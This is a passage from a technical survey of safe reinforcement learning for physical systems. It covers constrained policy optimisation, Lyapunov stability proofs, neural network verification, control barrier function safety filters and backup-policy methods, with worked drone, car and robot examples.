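PID more than halved the cost in each task and reduced the reward by 9% to 13%. The paper proposes a variant of CPO, which earned a reward of 45.5 on the ant task at a cost of 18.4. The same researchers tuned and ran the competing methods, so the comparison calls for caution. This also applies to *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), whose new method had violation rates below 0.5% on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with rewards close to the best of the older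 methods.

Results also vary between tasks and between closely related methods. *SteinGate* (2026) found that CPO, PCPO and another variant behaved very differently on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, even though all three use the same kind of trust region. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight environments, a method that tracks the remaining safety budget met its limit in two environments and behaved much like unconstrained PPO in the other six. An engineer should therefore compare two or three methods on the task at hand, and count violations throughout training as well as at the end.

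### Choosing a method

A fixed penalty makes sense when the cost of a violation is known, for example if each collision costs 200 in repairs, but it is a poor way to meet a stated limit. In the drone example, every penalty below 4/3 leads to 3 violations per flight and every penalty above it leads to none, so adjusting the penalty won't reliably give one. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a similar example and adds that penalties take a lot of effort to tune. In CPO's ant experiment, a penalty of 1 led to very large constraint violations, and with a penalty of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

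A multiplier is the simplest choice when the policy trains in a simulator and violations there do no harm. It works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, including those for language models, and each extra limit adds only one more number to update. A proportional term is easy to add and usually worth including.

CPO and PCPO suit training on real equipment when the starting policy is already within its limit, because a small trust region keeps each policy change small. Their updates take more computation than a multiplier's, and they limit average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. If even one violation would be unacceptable, the engineer also needs a filter that checks actions during training.

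A lender that updates a multiplier only when it deploys a new model should choose the gains in its update rule with particular care. Each round lasts months, so an oscillation that would waste an hour in a simulator would subject real applicants to an excessive acceptance gap for a year.

The curves of cost, reward and multiplier during training reveal most problems.

| Curves | Likely cause | Response |
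|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier rise and fall in cycles, with the multiplier peaking a quarter-cycle after the cost | Too little damping | Add or strengthen the proportional term |
| Multiplier jumps between extremes while reward stalls | Integral rate too high | Lower the rate and rely more on the proportional term |
| Multiplier keeps climbing while cost stays above the limit | No policy that the network can represent meets the limit | Loosen the limit or use a more flexible policy |
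| Cost far below the limit, with low reward | Multiplier started too high or is slow to fall | Start it lower |
| Cost jumps after a long quiet period | The policy has learned a new skill | Add a derivative term or shrink the updates |
| With CPO, cost falls slowly and reward does not improve | Repeated recovery steps | Start from a policy within the limit, or try PCPO |

Engineers should look at individual runs as well as averages. If three runs of the drone example cycle through 3, 0 and 0 violations per flight, but each reach 3 in a different round, their average in every round is one violation per flight. That is exactly the limit, although no policy in any of the runs had one violation per flight.

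## Proving that a learned policy stays in a safe region

Training under a constraint limits violations only on average. An engineer who wants a drone to stay in its corridor on every flight therefore has to prove that no step takes it out of a safe region. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, which reduces the proof to a condition on a single step.

### Lyapunov functions and their level sets

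Let $x^*$ be an equilibrium, a state that the closed loop maps to itself. A Lyapunov function $V$ gives every state a number such that

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < V(x) \ \text{ for } x \ne x^* \text{ with } V(x) \le c.$$

The level set $S_c$ contains all states with $V(x) \le c$. From any state in $S_c$, $V$ does not rise, so the next state is also in $S_c$, which makes the set invariant. If $S_c$ is bounded, and $V$ and the dynamics are continuous, the system converges to $x^*$. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges, and $S_c$ is a certified part of it. For the drone with the pilot's setting of $K = 0.22$, the distance from the path is a Lyapunov function, because it shrinks by 2% at every step.

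The safe region has to be a level set of $V$, because a decrease in $V$ does not guarantee that the system stays inside a region of any other shape. For example, the drone's state can be written as a point (sideways distance, sideways speed), in units where each step rotates the point clockwise by 45 degrees and moves it 10% closer to the origin. If $V$ is the sum of the squares of the two numbers, it falls by 19% at every step, from any state. But a drone that starts with a distance of 1 and an outward speed of 1 moves to a distance of 1.27, which is outside the square where both numbers are at most 1. It stays inside the circle of radius 1.5, which is a level set containing the starting point.

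### Allowing for errors in the model

Suppose that a learned model predicts that the drone's distance from its path halves at each step, and that the model's error is at most $0.1|x| + 0.05$ metres. Then

$$|x_{k+1}| \le 0.5\,|x_k| + 0.1\,|x_k| + 0.05 = 0.6\,|x_k| + 0.05.$$

If $|x_k| \le c$, the next distance is at most $0.6c + 0.05$, which is no larger than $c$ when $c \ge 0.05/0.4 = 0.125$. Every interval $|x| \le c$ with $c \ge 0.125$ is therefore invariant, including the 2-metre corridor. A drone that starts 2 metres off its path is within 14 centimetres of it after ten steps. The proof does not show that the drone reaches the path, because the constant part of the error can keep pushing it away.

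*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this argument. If each step multiplies $V$ by at most $1-\kappa$ and disturbances add at most $\nu$, then the level sets with $c \ge \nu/\kappa$ are invariant. In the drone example, $\kappa = 0.4$ and $\nu = 0.05$.

A larger error weakens the guarantee. The table keeps the constant part at 0.05 metres and changes the part proportional to distance.

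| Proportional error | Smallest certified interval |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 m |
| 0.3 | 0.25 m |
| 0.45 | 1 m |
| 0.48 | 2.5 m |
| 0.5 | None |

At 0.48, the smallest certified interval is wider than the corridor, so the engineer can no longer guarantee that the drone stays inside. The real drone may still be stable, because the calculation assumes the worst error at every step.

Ignoring a model's error is dangerous because the calculated safe region can include unsafe states. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows this for a pendulum balanced upright, using a model with the wrong mass and friction. The region calculated from that model alone includes states from which the controller cannot recover. The method produced a conservative region when it learned the model's error from data and allowed for the remaining uncertainty.

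### Enlarging the region with data

A learned model is usually most accurate near states the system has already visited. Suppose the drone model's error is at most $0.05 + q\,x^2$, where $q$ falls as data accumulate. An interval of size $c$ is then invariant when $0.5c + 0.05 + qc^2 \le c$, which sets both a smallest and a largest $c$. The largest certified $c$ is 0.36 metres for $q = 1$, 0.89 metres for $q = 0.5$ and 2.40 metres for $q = 0.2$. As data reduce $q$, the certified region grows and the drone can collect data further out.

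*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) turns this cycle into a learning algorithm. The algorithm starts with a policy that is safe in a small region and repeats four steps.

1. Improve the policy on the current model, with a penalty for breaking the Lyapunov condition.
2. Find the largest level set in which $V$ falls at every state, even under the worst error that the model's error bounds allow.
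3. Among the actions that are sure to keep the system in this set, pick the one with the most uncertain effect, and try it.
4. Add the measurement to the data and tighten the error bounds.

If an update shrinks the certified region, the engineer can go back to the previous policy.

Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction $\mu$ a standard deviation $\sigma$. A computer cannot test every state separately, so the algorithm tests a grid and requires a margin at each grid point:

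$$V(\mu) + L_V\,\beta\,\sigma < V(x) - L\,\tau.$$

The term $L_V\beta\sigma$ covers errors of up to $\beta$ standard deviations, where $L_V$ is the most $V$ can change when the state moves by one unit. The term $L\tau$ covers the states between grid points, where $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to the grid and $L$ limits how quickly the one-step change in $V$ can vary from state to state.

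The proof assumes that the engineer knows how fast the dynamics can vary between nearby states, since an abrupt change between grid points could otherwise go undetected. The error bounds must also be calibrated, meaning that they hold at all states and actions at once with a stated probability. This is hard to ensure if the policy's own data bias the model. The engineer also needs a Lyapunov function and a starting policy that works in a small region. With further conditions on the measurement noise and the model's error, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, learning never takes the system out of its region of attraction. The idealised algorithm also explores as much as one that starts from the same region and is given the dynamics there to a chosen accuracy.

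They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular speed. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle, and the initial model left out friction and had its mass set too low. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond its initial size and still lay inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

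The guarantee in this experiment was weaker than the theorem's. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical error bounds were wide enough to make learning slow. With this value, the bound is likely to hold at any given state but not at every state at once. If it holds with 95% probability at each of 10,000 grid points, it fails at 500 of them on average. Most of those failures may be harmless, because $V$ often falls by more than the test requires, but the engineer no longer has a proof for the whole region.

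### Turning a cost limit into a condition on each state

Lyapunov functions can also enforce a limit $d$ on expected cumulative cost. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a function $L(x)$ that acts as a budget for the rest of the episode. With $g(x)$ as the cost in state $x$ and $x'$ as the next state, a policy must satisfy

$$g(x) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(x')\big] \le L(x) \ \text{ for every state } x, \qquad L(x_0) \le d.$$

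At each state $x$, the immediate cost plus the expected budget at the next state must not exceed the current budget $L(x)$. Summing these inequalities over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(x_0)$, which is at most $d$.

The budget comes from a policy that already meets the limit. Suppose a robot may hit 5 obstacles per trip on average, and its current policy hits 2 in trips that average 30 steps. Spreading the 3 unused hits evenly over the 30 steps gives 0.1 per step. The budget in any state is then the average number of hits the current policy would still make from there, plus 0.1 for each step it would still take. At the start this is $2 + 3 = 5$.

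In a state with 0.5 expected hits and 10 expected steps to go, the budget is 1.5. If there is no obstacle in that state, the current policy's action leads to an average budget of 1.4. The new policy uses the mix of actions with the best reward among those that lead to an average of at most 1.5. The next update starts from this new policy.

Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence meets the limit, whereas primal-dual training can violate it until the multiplier adjusts. The proof assumes a finite number of states and known dynamics. It guarantees that the sequence reaches the best policy only if the starting policy is already close to it.

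The test used a grid of 625 cells, where a robot had to reach a goal while hitting at most 5 obstacles on average. One move in twenty went in a random direction. With known dynamics, the policy-iteration algorithm stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density. Older conservative methods were also safe but barely improved on the starting policy. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser.

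Other tested versions used neural networks to learn from experience, starting from a random policy. Once these versions found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward and violated the limit more, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier.

Speed and steering can take infinitely many values, so a robot cannot compare every mix of actions. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, offer two solutions. The first projects the network's parameters back to values that satisfy the condition on average over sampled states. With one particular approximation, this gives the same constraint as CPO. The second corrects each action. If the network proposes $u$ and the previous policy would take $u_B$, the corrected action is

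$$u - \frac{\big(h^\top(u-u_B) - \epsilon\big)_+}{h^\top h}\,h,$$

where $h$ is the rate at which expected cost rises with the action, and $\epsilon$ is the unused budget per step. Suppose the previous policy would drive at 0.5 m/s, the network proposes 0.9, each extra metre per second adds 2 to the expected cost, and $\epsilon = 0.4$. The robot may then drive 0.2 m/s faster than before, so the corrected speed is 0.7.

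On simulated locomotion tasks, both versions of the Lyapunov method quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method hovered around it. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than projecting parameters. Results were worse in a simulated navigation task that limited collision energy, where every method finished training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the others.

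One of the trained policies then drove a real robot 500 metres through an office, avoiding people walking past. The robot also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. The run shows that the method can control a real robot with laser sensors, but the proof no longer applies exactly when the estimates of cost are learned.

### Staying where training data are dense

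Another way to limit model error is to keep the system in situations that resemble its training data. Checking the density of the data one action at a time is not enough, because a familiar action can lead to a place from which every continuation is unfamiliar. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore score each action by the worst density that must follow. With $P(x,u)$ as the density of the training data, the score is

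$$G(x_0,u_0) = \min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\ \max_{k\ge 0}\ \big[-\log P(x_k,u_k)\big].$$

A low score means that some sequence of later actions keeps the system where the training data is dense forever. Suppose a drone can turn left or right, and the engineer wants a data density of at least 0.05.

| Action | Density now | Lowest density later, with the best later actions | Lowest density overall |
|---|---|---|---|
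| Left | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A one-step check permits both turns and rates the left turn as more familiar, but the score $G$ rules out the left turn. The one-second check that passed the car 30 metres from a wall had the same problem as the one-step check.

Planning further ahead does not solve this problem. For every horizon $H$, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which a planner that checks $H$ steps ahead reaches a dead end just beyond those steps, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data. In the same case, limiting $G$ keeps the density at or above $1/(2(H+1))$, which is about 4.5% when $H = 10$.

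An algorithm can compute $G$ by starting from $-\log P$ and repeatedly replacing each value with the larger of $-\log P$ for the current action and the lowest value of $G$ available at the next state. Kang and colleagues train a neural network to do this from recorded data. The result depends heavily on how the data were collected. In their example of an unstable system, data from random actions supported only a small invariant region at high density, while data from a stabilising controller preserved most of the dense region.

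Errors in the learned score weaken the guarantee. Discounting the future also weakens it, though it makes training easier to analyse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a guaranteed density of 0.1 falls to about 0.002 after 100 steps, even without any other error. High data density also does not ensure safety, because if the logs contain many crashes, the states that lead to a crash may be dense too.

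The threshold also involves a trade-off. Kang and colleagues tested different thresholds on a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop to a target. The robot fell over with a low threshold, stood still with a high one, and reached the target with an intermediate one.

### Verifying neural Lyapunov functions

For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate for $V$. For other systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as $V$, often together with the controller. Training checks the condition only at sampled states, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that a separate step must verify it over the whole region. A common procedure searches for states that violate the condition, adds them to the training data and retrains. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that none exist.

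Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN replace each non-linear part of a network with straight-line bounds. Suppose the quantity to prove positive is

$$F(x) = 0.3 + \max(0,x) - 0.5x \quad \text{for } x \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

Replacing $\max(0,x)$ with its simplest lower bound, zero, gives $F(x) \ge 0.3 - 0.5x$, a bound that falls to −0.2. This neither proves nor refutes the claim, so the verifier splits the range at zero. $F$ equals $0.3 - 0.5x$ on the left half and $0.3 + 0.5x$ on the right. Each expression is at least 0.3 on its half, which completes the proof. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

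These verifiers work on boxes, while Lyapunov guarantees apply to level sets. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore check whether, for every state $x$ in a box, either $V$ falls sufficiently and the next state is still in the box, or $V(x)$ is at least a threshold $\rho$. If so, the states in the box with $V(x) < \rho$ form an invariant set. The same software can check barrier functions, which require the system to stay in a safe set but not to converge.

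Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, applied this kind of verification to simulated systems of increasing size. Their network for $V$ is not exactly zero at the target, so the condition can fail nearby. They therefore exclude a small level set around the target from the check and prove that the system enters this set and stays there.

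| System | State variables | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and two others | 2 | Proof that the system reaches the small set and stays | About 4 seconds or less |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Drone flying in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that one level set is invariant | 58 hours |
| Drone flying in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million simulated flights converged | – |

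An older solver, dReal, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable systems and returned no answer for the cart. The proof for the six-variable drone covers only a very thin band around the edge of the level set, which is enough to show that the drone cannot cross the edge, but not that it converges. For the twelve-variable drone, longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. If the million starting points were independent random draws, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million starts fail to converge in the simulator.

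*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports invariant regions for a ring of linked components with up to eight state variables. With two variables, the region covers 87% of the tested range, compared with 60% for a standard linear controller. With eight, it covers 0.85%, compared with 0.55%. Part of this drop is geometric, because in eight dimensions a box with sides 55% as long as the full range also fills about 0.85% of it. Each component has its own control input, which makes the ring easier to stabilise than a drone.

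Some recent proofs involve dynamics learned from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three state variables. In a benchmark described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network approximates the dynamics of the six-variable drone. A proof on this benchmark applies to the network's approximation, so a guarantee for the real drone would also need a bound on the network's error, as in the example with the 0.125-metre interval.

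### Whether the proofs can scale

The main objection to these methods is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for a pendulum, a trillion for the six-variable drone and $10^{24}$ for the twelve-variable one. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their grid. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which certifies systems with random disturbances, describes high dimension as a major obstacle to generating training data and to verification.

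Engineers can train networks that are easier to verify. Li and colleagues' tutorial reports that including the verifier's bounds in the training objective made a controller for the six-variable drone five times faster to verify. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network designs that make $V$ positive automatically, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. It also enlarges the certified region without retraining the network. Both approaches reduce the work of verification, but that work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each extra variable multiplies the work by 10, a verifier 10,000 times faster can handle only four more variables.

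Slow verification can still be useful. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a machine can keep running a certified policy for as long as the engineer needs to prepare the next one. A 58-hour proof is acceptable for a controller that changes once a month, but not for one that changes every hour. Many useful controllers also have few state variables; the path-tracking benchmark has two.

For larger systems, engineers must accept a weaker guarantee. They can prove only that the system stays in a region, estimate the failure rate from simulated runs, or use the approximate cost budgets of Chow and colleagues. They can also check each action as the policy proposes it, which avoids verifying the policy at every state but still requires a known safe region.

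## Correcting unsafe actions before they are carried out

The 58-hour proof for the six-variable drone covers only one policy, so every retrained policy needs a new proof. A safety filter avoids this by checking each action when the policy proposes it, whatever the policy is. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes it as an automatic process that monitors a running system and changes any intended action that could lead to a catastrophic failure.

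*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into three parts. A monitor scores how safe the proposed action is, a fallback policy supplies a safe alternative, and an intervention rule determines when and how the filter uses it. The simplest rule, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) also uses, is a switch. If $\Delta(x,u)$ is the monitor's score and $\pi_f$ is the fallback policy, the system carries out

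$$u_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \Delta(x,u) > 0,\\ \pi_f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. It is travelling at that speed 50 metres from the wall, and the policy proposes to hold its speed for another second. The monitor predicts that this would leave the car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, which is outside the feasible region. The filter therefore brakes fully. A second later the car is travelling at 15 m/s with 32.5 metres left, 10 metres more than it needs to stop.

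A Simplex architecture is a system that hands control to a verified backup in this way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that the switch must happen early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching. The engineer also needs a rule for handing control back, or the system may keep switching between the two controllers.

Braking fully right away is more than the car needs, because it can brake at 2.3 m/s² for the next second, then fully, and still stop just at the wall. Hsu and colleagues call a filter least restrictive if it allows every action that keeps the next state inside the maximal feasible region. They prove that the best policy used with such a filter performs as well as the best safe policy. The designer can therefore train the policy only for its task and rely on the filter for safety.

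This result requires knowing the maximal feasible region. A filter that uses a smaller region is still safe but interferes with the task. In the extreme case, it only allows a robot to stand still. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

### The barrier condition

A common way to build a filter is to choose a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe, and to limit how fast it can fall. With a decay rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1, each step must satisfy

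$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_k).$$

Applying this condition repeatedly gives $h(x_k) \ge (1-\eta)^k h(x_0)$, so $h$ never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. The function $h$ is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every safe state, some available action satisfies the condition.

The filter then looks for the action closest to the proposed one. Let $\hat f$ be the model of the dynamics and $\rho$ a margin for its errors. The filter solves

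$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(\hat f(x,u)\big) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x) + \rho, \qquad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}.$$

If the predicted value of $h$ depends linearly on the action, this is a quadratic programme, which a computer solves quickly. With a single constraint $a^\top u \ge b$ and no actuator limits, the answer is a formula:

$$u_{\text{exec}} = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{(b - a^\top u_{\text{prop}})_+}{a^\top a}\,a.$$

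Suppose a system is at position $x = 8$, must not pass 10, and each action is added to its position. Let $h = 10 - x = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, so the next value of $h$ must be at least half the current value, or 1. The action can then be at most 1, and the correction therefore reduces a proposed action of 3 to 1. With a margin of 0.4, the predicted next value of $h$ must be at least 1.4, which reduces the action to 0.6.

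The last column of the table shows what happens if the action's true effect is 2.5 times the modelled one.

| Filter | Executed action | Next position if the model is right | Next position if the effect is 2.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 15.5 |
| $\eta = 0.5$, no margin | 1 | 9 | 10.5 |
| $\eta = 0.5$, margin 0.4 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| $\eta = 0.4$, no margin | 0.8 | 8.8 | 10 |

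The margin works here but not from every position. From position 5, the same filter allows an action of 2.1, which actually moves the system by 5.25, to 10.25, past the limit. The fixed margin is too small there because the error in this example grows with the action. A decay rate of 0.4 or less keeps the system within the limit from any safe position, because the system then covers at most $2.5 \times 0.4 = 100\%$ of the remaining distance. A margin is the right protection against an error of fixed size, such as a gust that can push the system by up to 0.4 at each step, since a low decay rate alone would let the gust push a system at position 10 over the limit. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin that varies with the state and is wider where the learned model is less certain.

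When an action has several components, the filter changes only those that affect the constraint. If a drone proposes to move 3 units towards a wall and 2 units along it, the filter above reduces the movement towards the wall to 1 unit and leaves the movement along it unchanged.

### When no action is good enough

The distance $s$ to the wall does not work as a barrier for the car. At 50 metres, a filter with $h = s$ and $\eta = 0.5$ lets the car hold its speed, because the car will still be 30 metres away a second later, which is more than half of 50. From there, the filter requires at least 15 metres to remain after the next step. That would take braking at 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can do, so the filter has no admissible action and the car will hit the wall.

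A barrier that includes the speed avoids this. With $h = s - v^2/10$, which is non-negative exactly in the car's feasible region, full braking is always admissible. At 50 metres this filter brakes at 3.6 m/s². Kushwaha and Biron (2026) face the same difficulty with a drone's altitude in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, since thrust changes the vertical speed in one step but the altitude only later. They add a second barrier that combines altitude and vertical speed.

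Actuator limits also restrict how large the margin can be. Suppose the system with its limit at 10 can take actions between −3 and 3. With a margin of 4, the filter requires $u \le 0.5h - 4$, and no available action satisfies this once the system is past position 8. Kushwaha and Biron check for this problem before training by calculating an authority ratio. This is the most that an action can change the barrier in one step, measured from the middle of the action range, divided by the margin. In the example, the ratio is 0.75 for a margin of 4 and 7.5 for a margin of 0.4. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning.

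The filter must return an action even when none is admissible. A common solution is to add a slack variable $\xi \ge 0$ that relaxes the constraint, and to penalise its use. With a quadratic penalty $k\xi^2$, as in *CAPSULE*, the filter relaxes the constraint slightly even when an admissible action exists. For the proposed action of 3 with $k = 100$, it would execute about 1.02 instead of 1. Kushwaha and Biron use a penalty proportional to $\xi$. If the penalty's weight is above a threshold (4 in this example), the filter relaxes the constraint only when no action is admissible.

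In one of their simulated tasks, the filter had too little authority to keep a robot inside a narrow corridor. The robot has to turn before it can push away from a wall, and a filter that looks one step ahead cannot plan this. The authority ratio was 0.91, and the filter needed slack on 10.6% of steps. The robot left the corridor in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier and no filter. In another task, where the robot circles inside a square, the ratio was 1.38 and the filter kept every episode safe. Both ratios were below the warning level of 2, so the warning was a false alarm in one of the two tasks.

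A drone in the same study could vary its thrust by only 10% either side of what it needs to hover. Making it 5% heavier took up half of its spare upward thrust, and the filtered policy then broke the altitude limit in every three-dimensional test flight. Replacing the learned model in the filter with the simulator's own equations for the normal drone gave the same result. A policy trained with a penalty for violations also failed in 65% of these flights when hovering and 73% when following a path.

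### Computing the whole safe region

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the maximal feasible region itself. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance to failure in state $x$, negative once the system has failed, and let $d$ be a disturbance within known bounds. The method looks for the function $V$ that satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

An algorithm starts with $V = \ell$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. $V(x)$ is then the smallest distance to failure the system will reach if the controller acts optimally against the worst possible disturbance. States with $V \ge 0$ form the maximal feasible region. For the car, this gives $V = s - v^2/10$, which is the barrier that worked. The filter passes the policy's actions while $V$ is well above zero and applies the maximising action at the boundary.

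The filter only has to look up a value at run time. The heavy computation happens beforehand, because the standard method stores $V$ on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the grids used to check Lyapunov functions. The engineer also needs to know the dynamics and a bound on the disturbance.

### Planning ahead at every step

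At each step while the system runs, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, satisfies every constraint and brings the system to a small set of states that the engineer already knows to be safe. The system carries out the first action, and the filter plans again. If the model is exact and a first plan exists, a plan exists at every later step, because the filter can follow the rest of the previous plan and then keep the system in the final set.

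For the car, the final set can be "standing still in front of the wall". When the car is 50 metres from the wall, the filter finds the plan that begins with braking at 2.3 m/s². The planning horizon has to be long enough for the car to reach the final set. At 20 m/s the car takes at least four seconds to stop, so a filter that plans three seconds ahead finds no plan, even on an empty road.

Predictive control optimises a whole sequence of actions for each decision, which may be too slow for a fast robot. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* describes a choice between invariant sets, which scale poorly, and predictive control, which takes a lot of computation at run time.

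Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the dynamics and the barrier of a predictive filter from data. Their planner samples many action sequences and discards those in which the barrier is expected to fall too fast. They also bound the chance of leaving the safe set, but the bound can be weak. Suppose the barrier starts at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, does not fall on average, and varies at each step with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 100 steps, an earlier bound puts the chance of leaving the safe set at 59% at most. The new bound, which uses the rarity of large Gaussian disturbances, lowers this to about 35%.

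*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for a set number of steps, because these robots often fall several steps after the mistake that caused the fall. A filter then uses this prediction to correct the action with a one-line formula like the one above, so it does not have to plan. In simulation, the robot fell less often under pushes, noisy actions and rough ground. Longer horizons caught more delayed failures but made the network harder to train and sometimes too cautious. Because the network's prediction is an estimate, the filter lacks the guarantee that an exact barrier gives.

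### Scaling up with a backup policy

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee the safety of a drone with ten state variables without calculating a safe region. Their method requires a small base set around a steady state, such as hovering, a simple controller that provably keeps the system in that set, and a backup policy that steers the system to it. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path stays within the limits and reaches the base set in time, the current state is safe, because the drone could follow that path and then stay in the base set.

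The backup policy can be an unverified neural network because the filter checks its path each time. A poor backup policy only makes the filter more restrictive. From a safe state, the backup policy's action is always admissible and within the actuator limits, so the filter always has an action it can apply.

Training has two phases. In the first, the backup policy receives a reward of $\beta^N$ for reaching the base set safely in $N$ steps and zero if it breaks a limit or never arrives. With $\beta = 0.99$, the reward is 0.90 for arriving in 10 steps and 0.61 for 50, so the policy learns to recover quickly, which enlarges the set of states from which it can recover. In the second phase, the task policy learns with the filter attached to its output.

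The drone's target path was a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, but the height limit was 3 metres, so no policy could both follow the path exactly and stay safe. The researchers trained each method ten times and flew 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
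| CBF filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The learned backup policy could recover from 69% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed policy. On a simpler task with three state variables, Yun and colleagues also computed the maximal region using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. With a longer backup horizon, the learned policy's region covered 98% of the maximal region in the slice they compared.

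Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls raised the number of inequalities in the filter from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only to 0.82 milliseconds. The main computation that depends on the number of state variables grows with the cube of that number, so going from 10 variables to 20 multiplies it by eight. On a grid with 100 values per variable, the same change multiplies the work by $10^{20}$.

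The proof assumes that the filter has an exact model of the dynamics, without disturbances, and that it checks the simulated path at closely spaced times. The tests were in simulation, where the first assumption holds. On a real drone with an unfamiliar payload, the filter would need to allow for the difference between its model and the drone's actual dynamics.

### How a filter can leave a system stuck

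A filter guarantees safety but can stop the system from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot on a flat floor is heading for the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). When the robot is at (4, 0), on the edge of the obstacle farthest from the origin, the controller's command points straight into the obstacle. The filter removes all motion in that direction, so the robot stays where it is.

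Whether the robot gets stuck at this point depends on the controller. If the controller corrects both coordinates equally strongly, a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle. If it corrects the sideways coordinate five times as strongly, a robot that arrives within about 41 degrees of the point slides back to it and stays there permanently. On its own, either controller would bring the robot to the origin.

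*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) tunes the controller and the filter together to prevent this. The method adjusts the controller's gains, the filter's decay rate and the weights that set how heavily the filter penalises corrections in each direction. Each update simulates the filtered system from 512 starting points and penalises paths that stay far from the goal. A Lyapunov condition keeps the unfiltered controller stable after every update.

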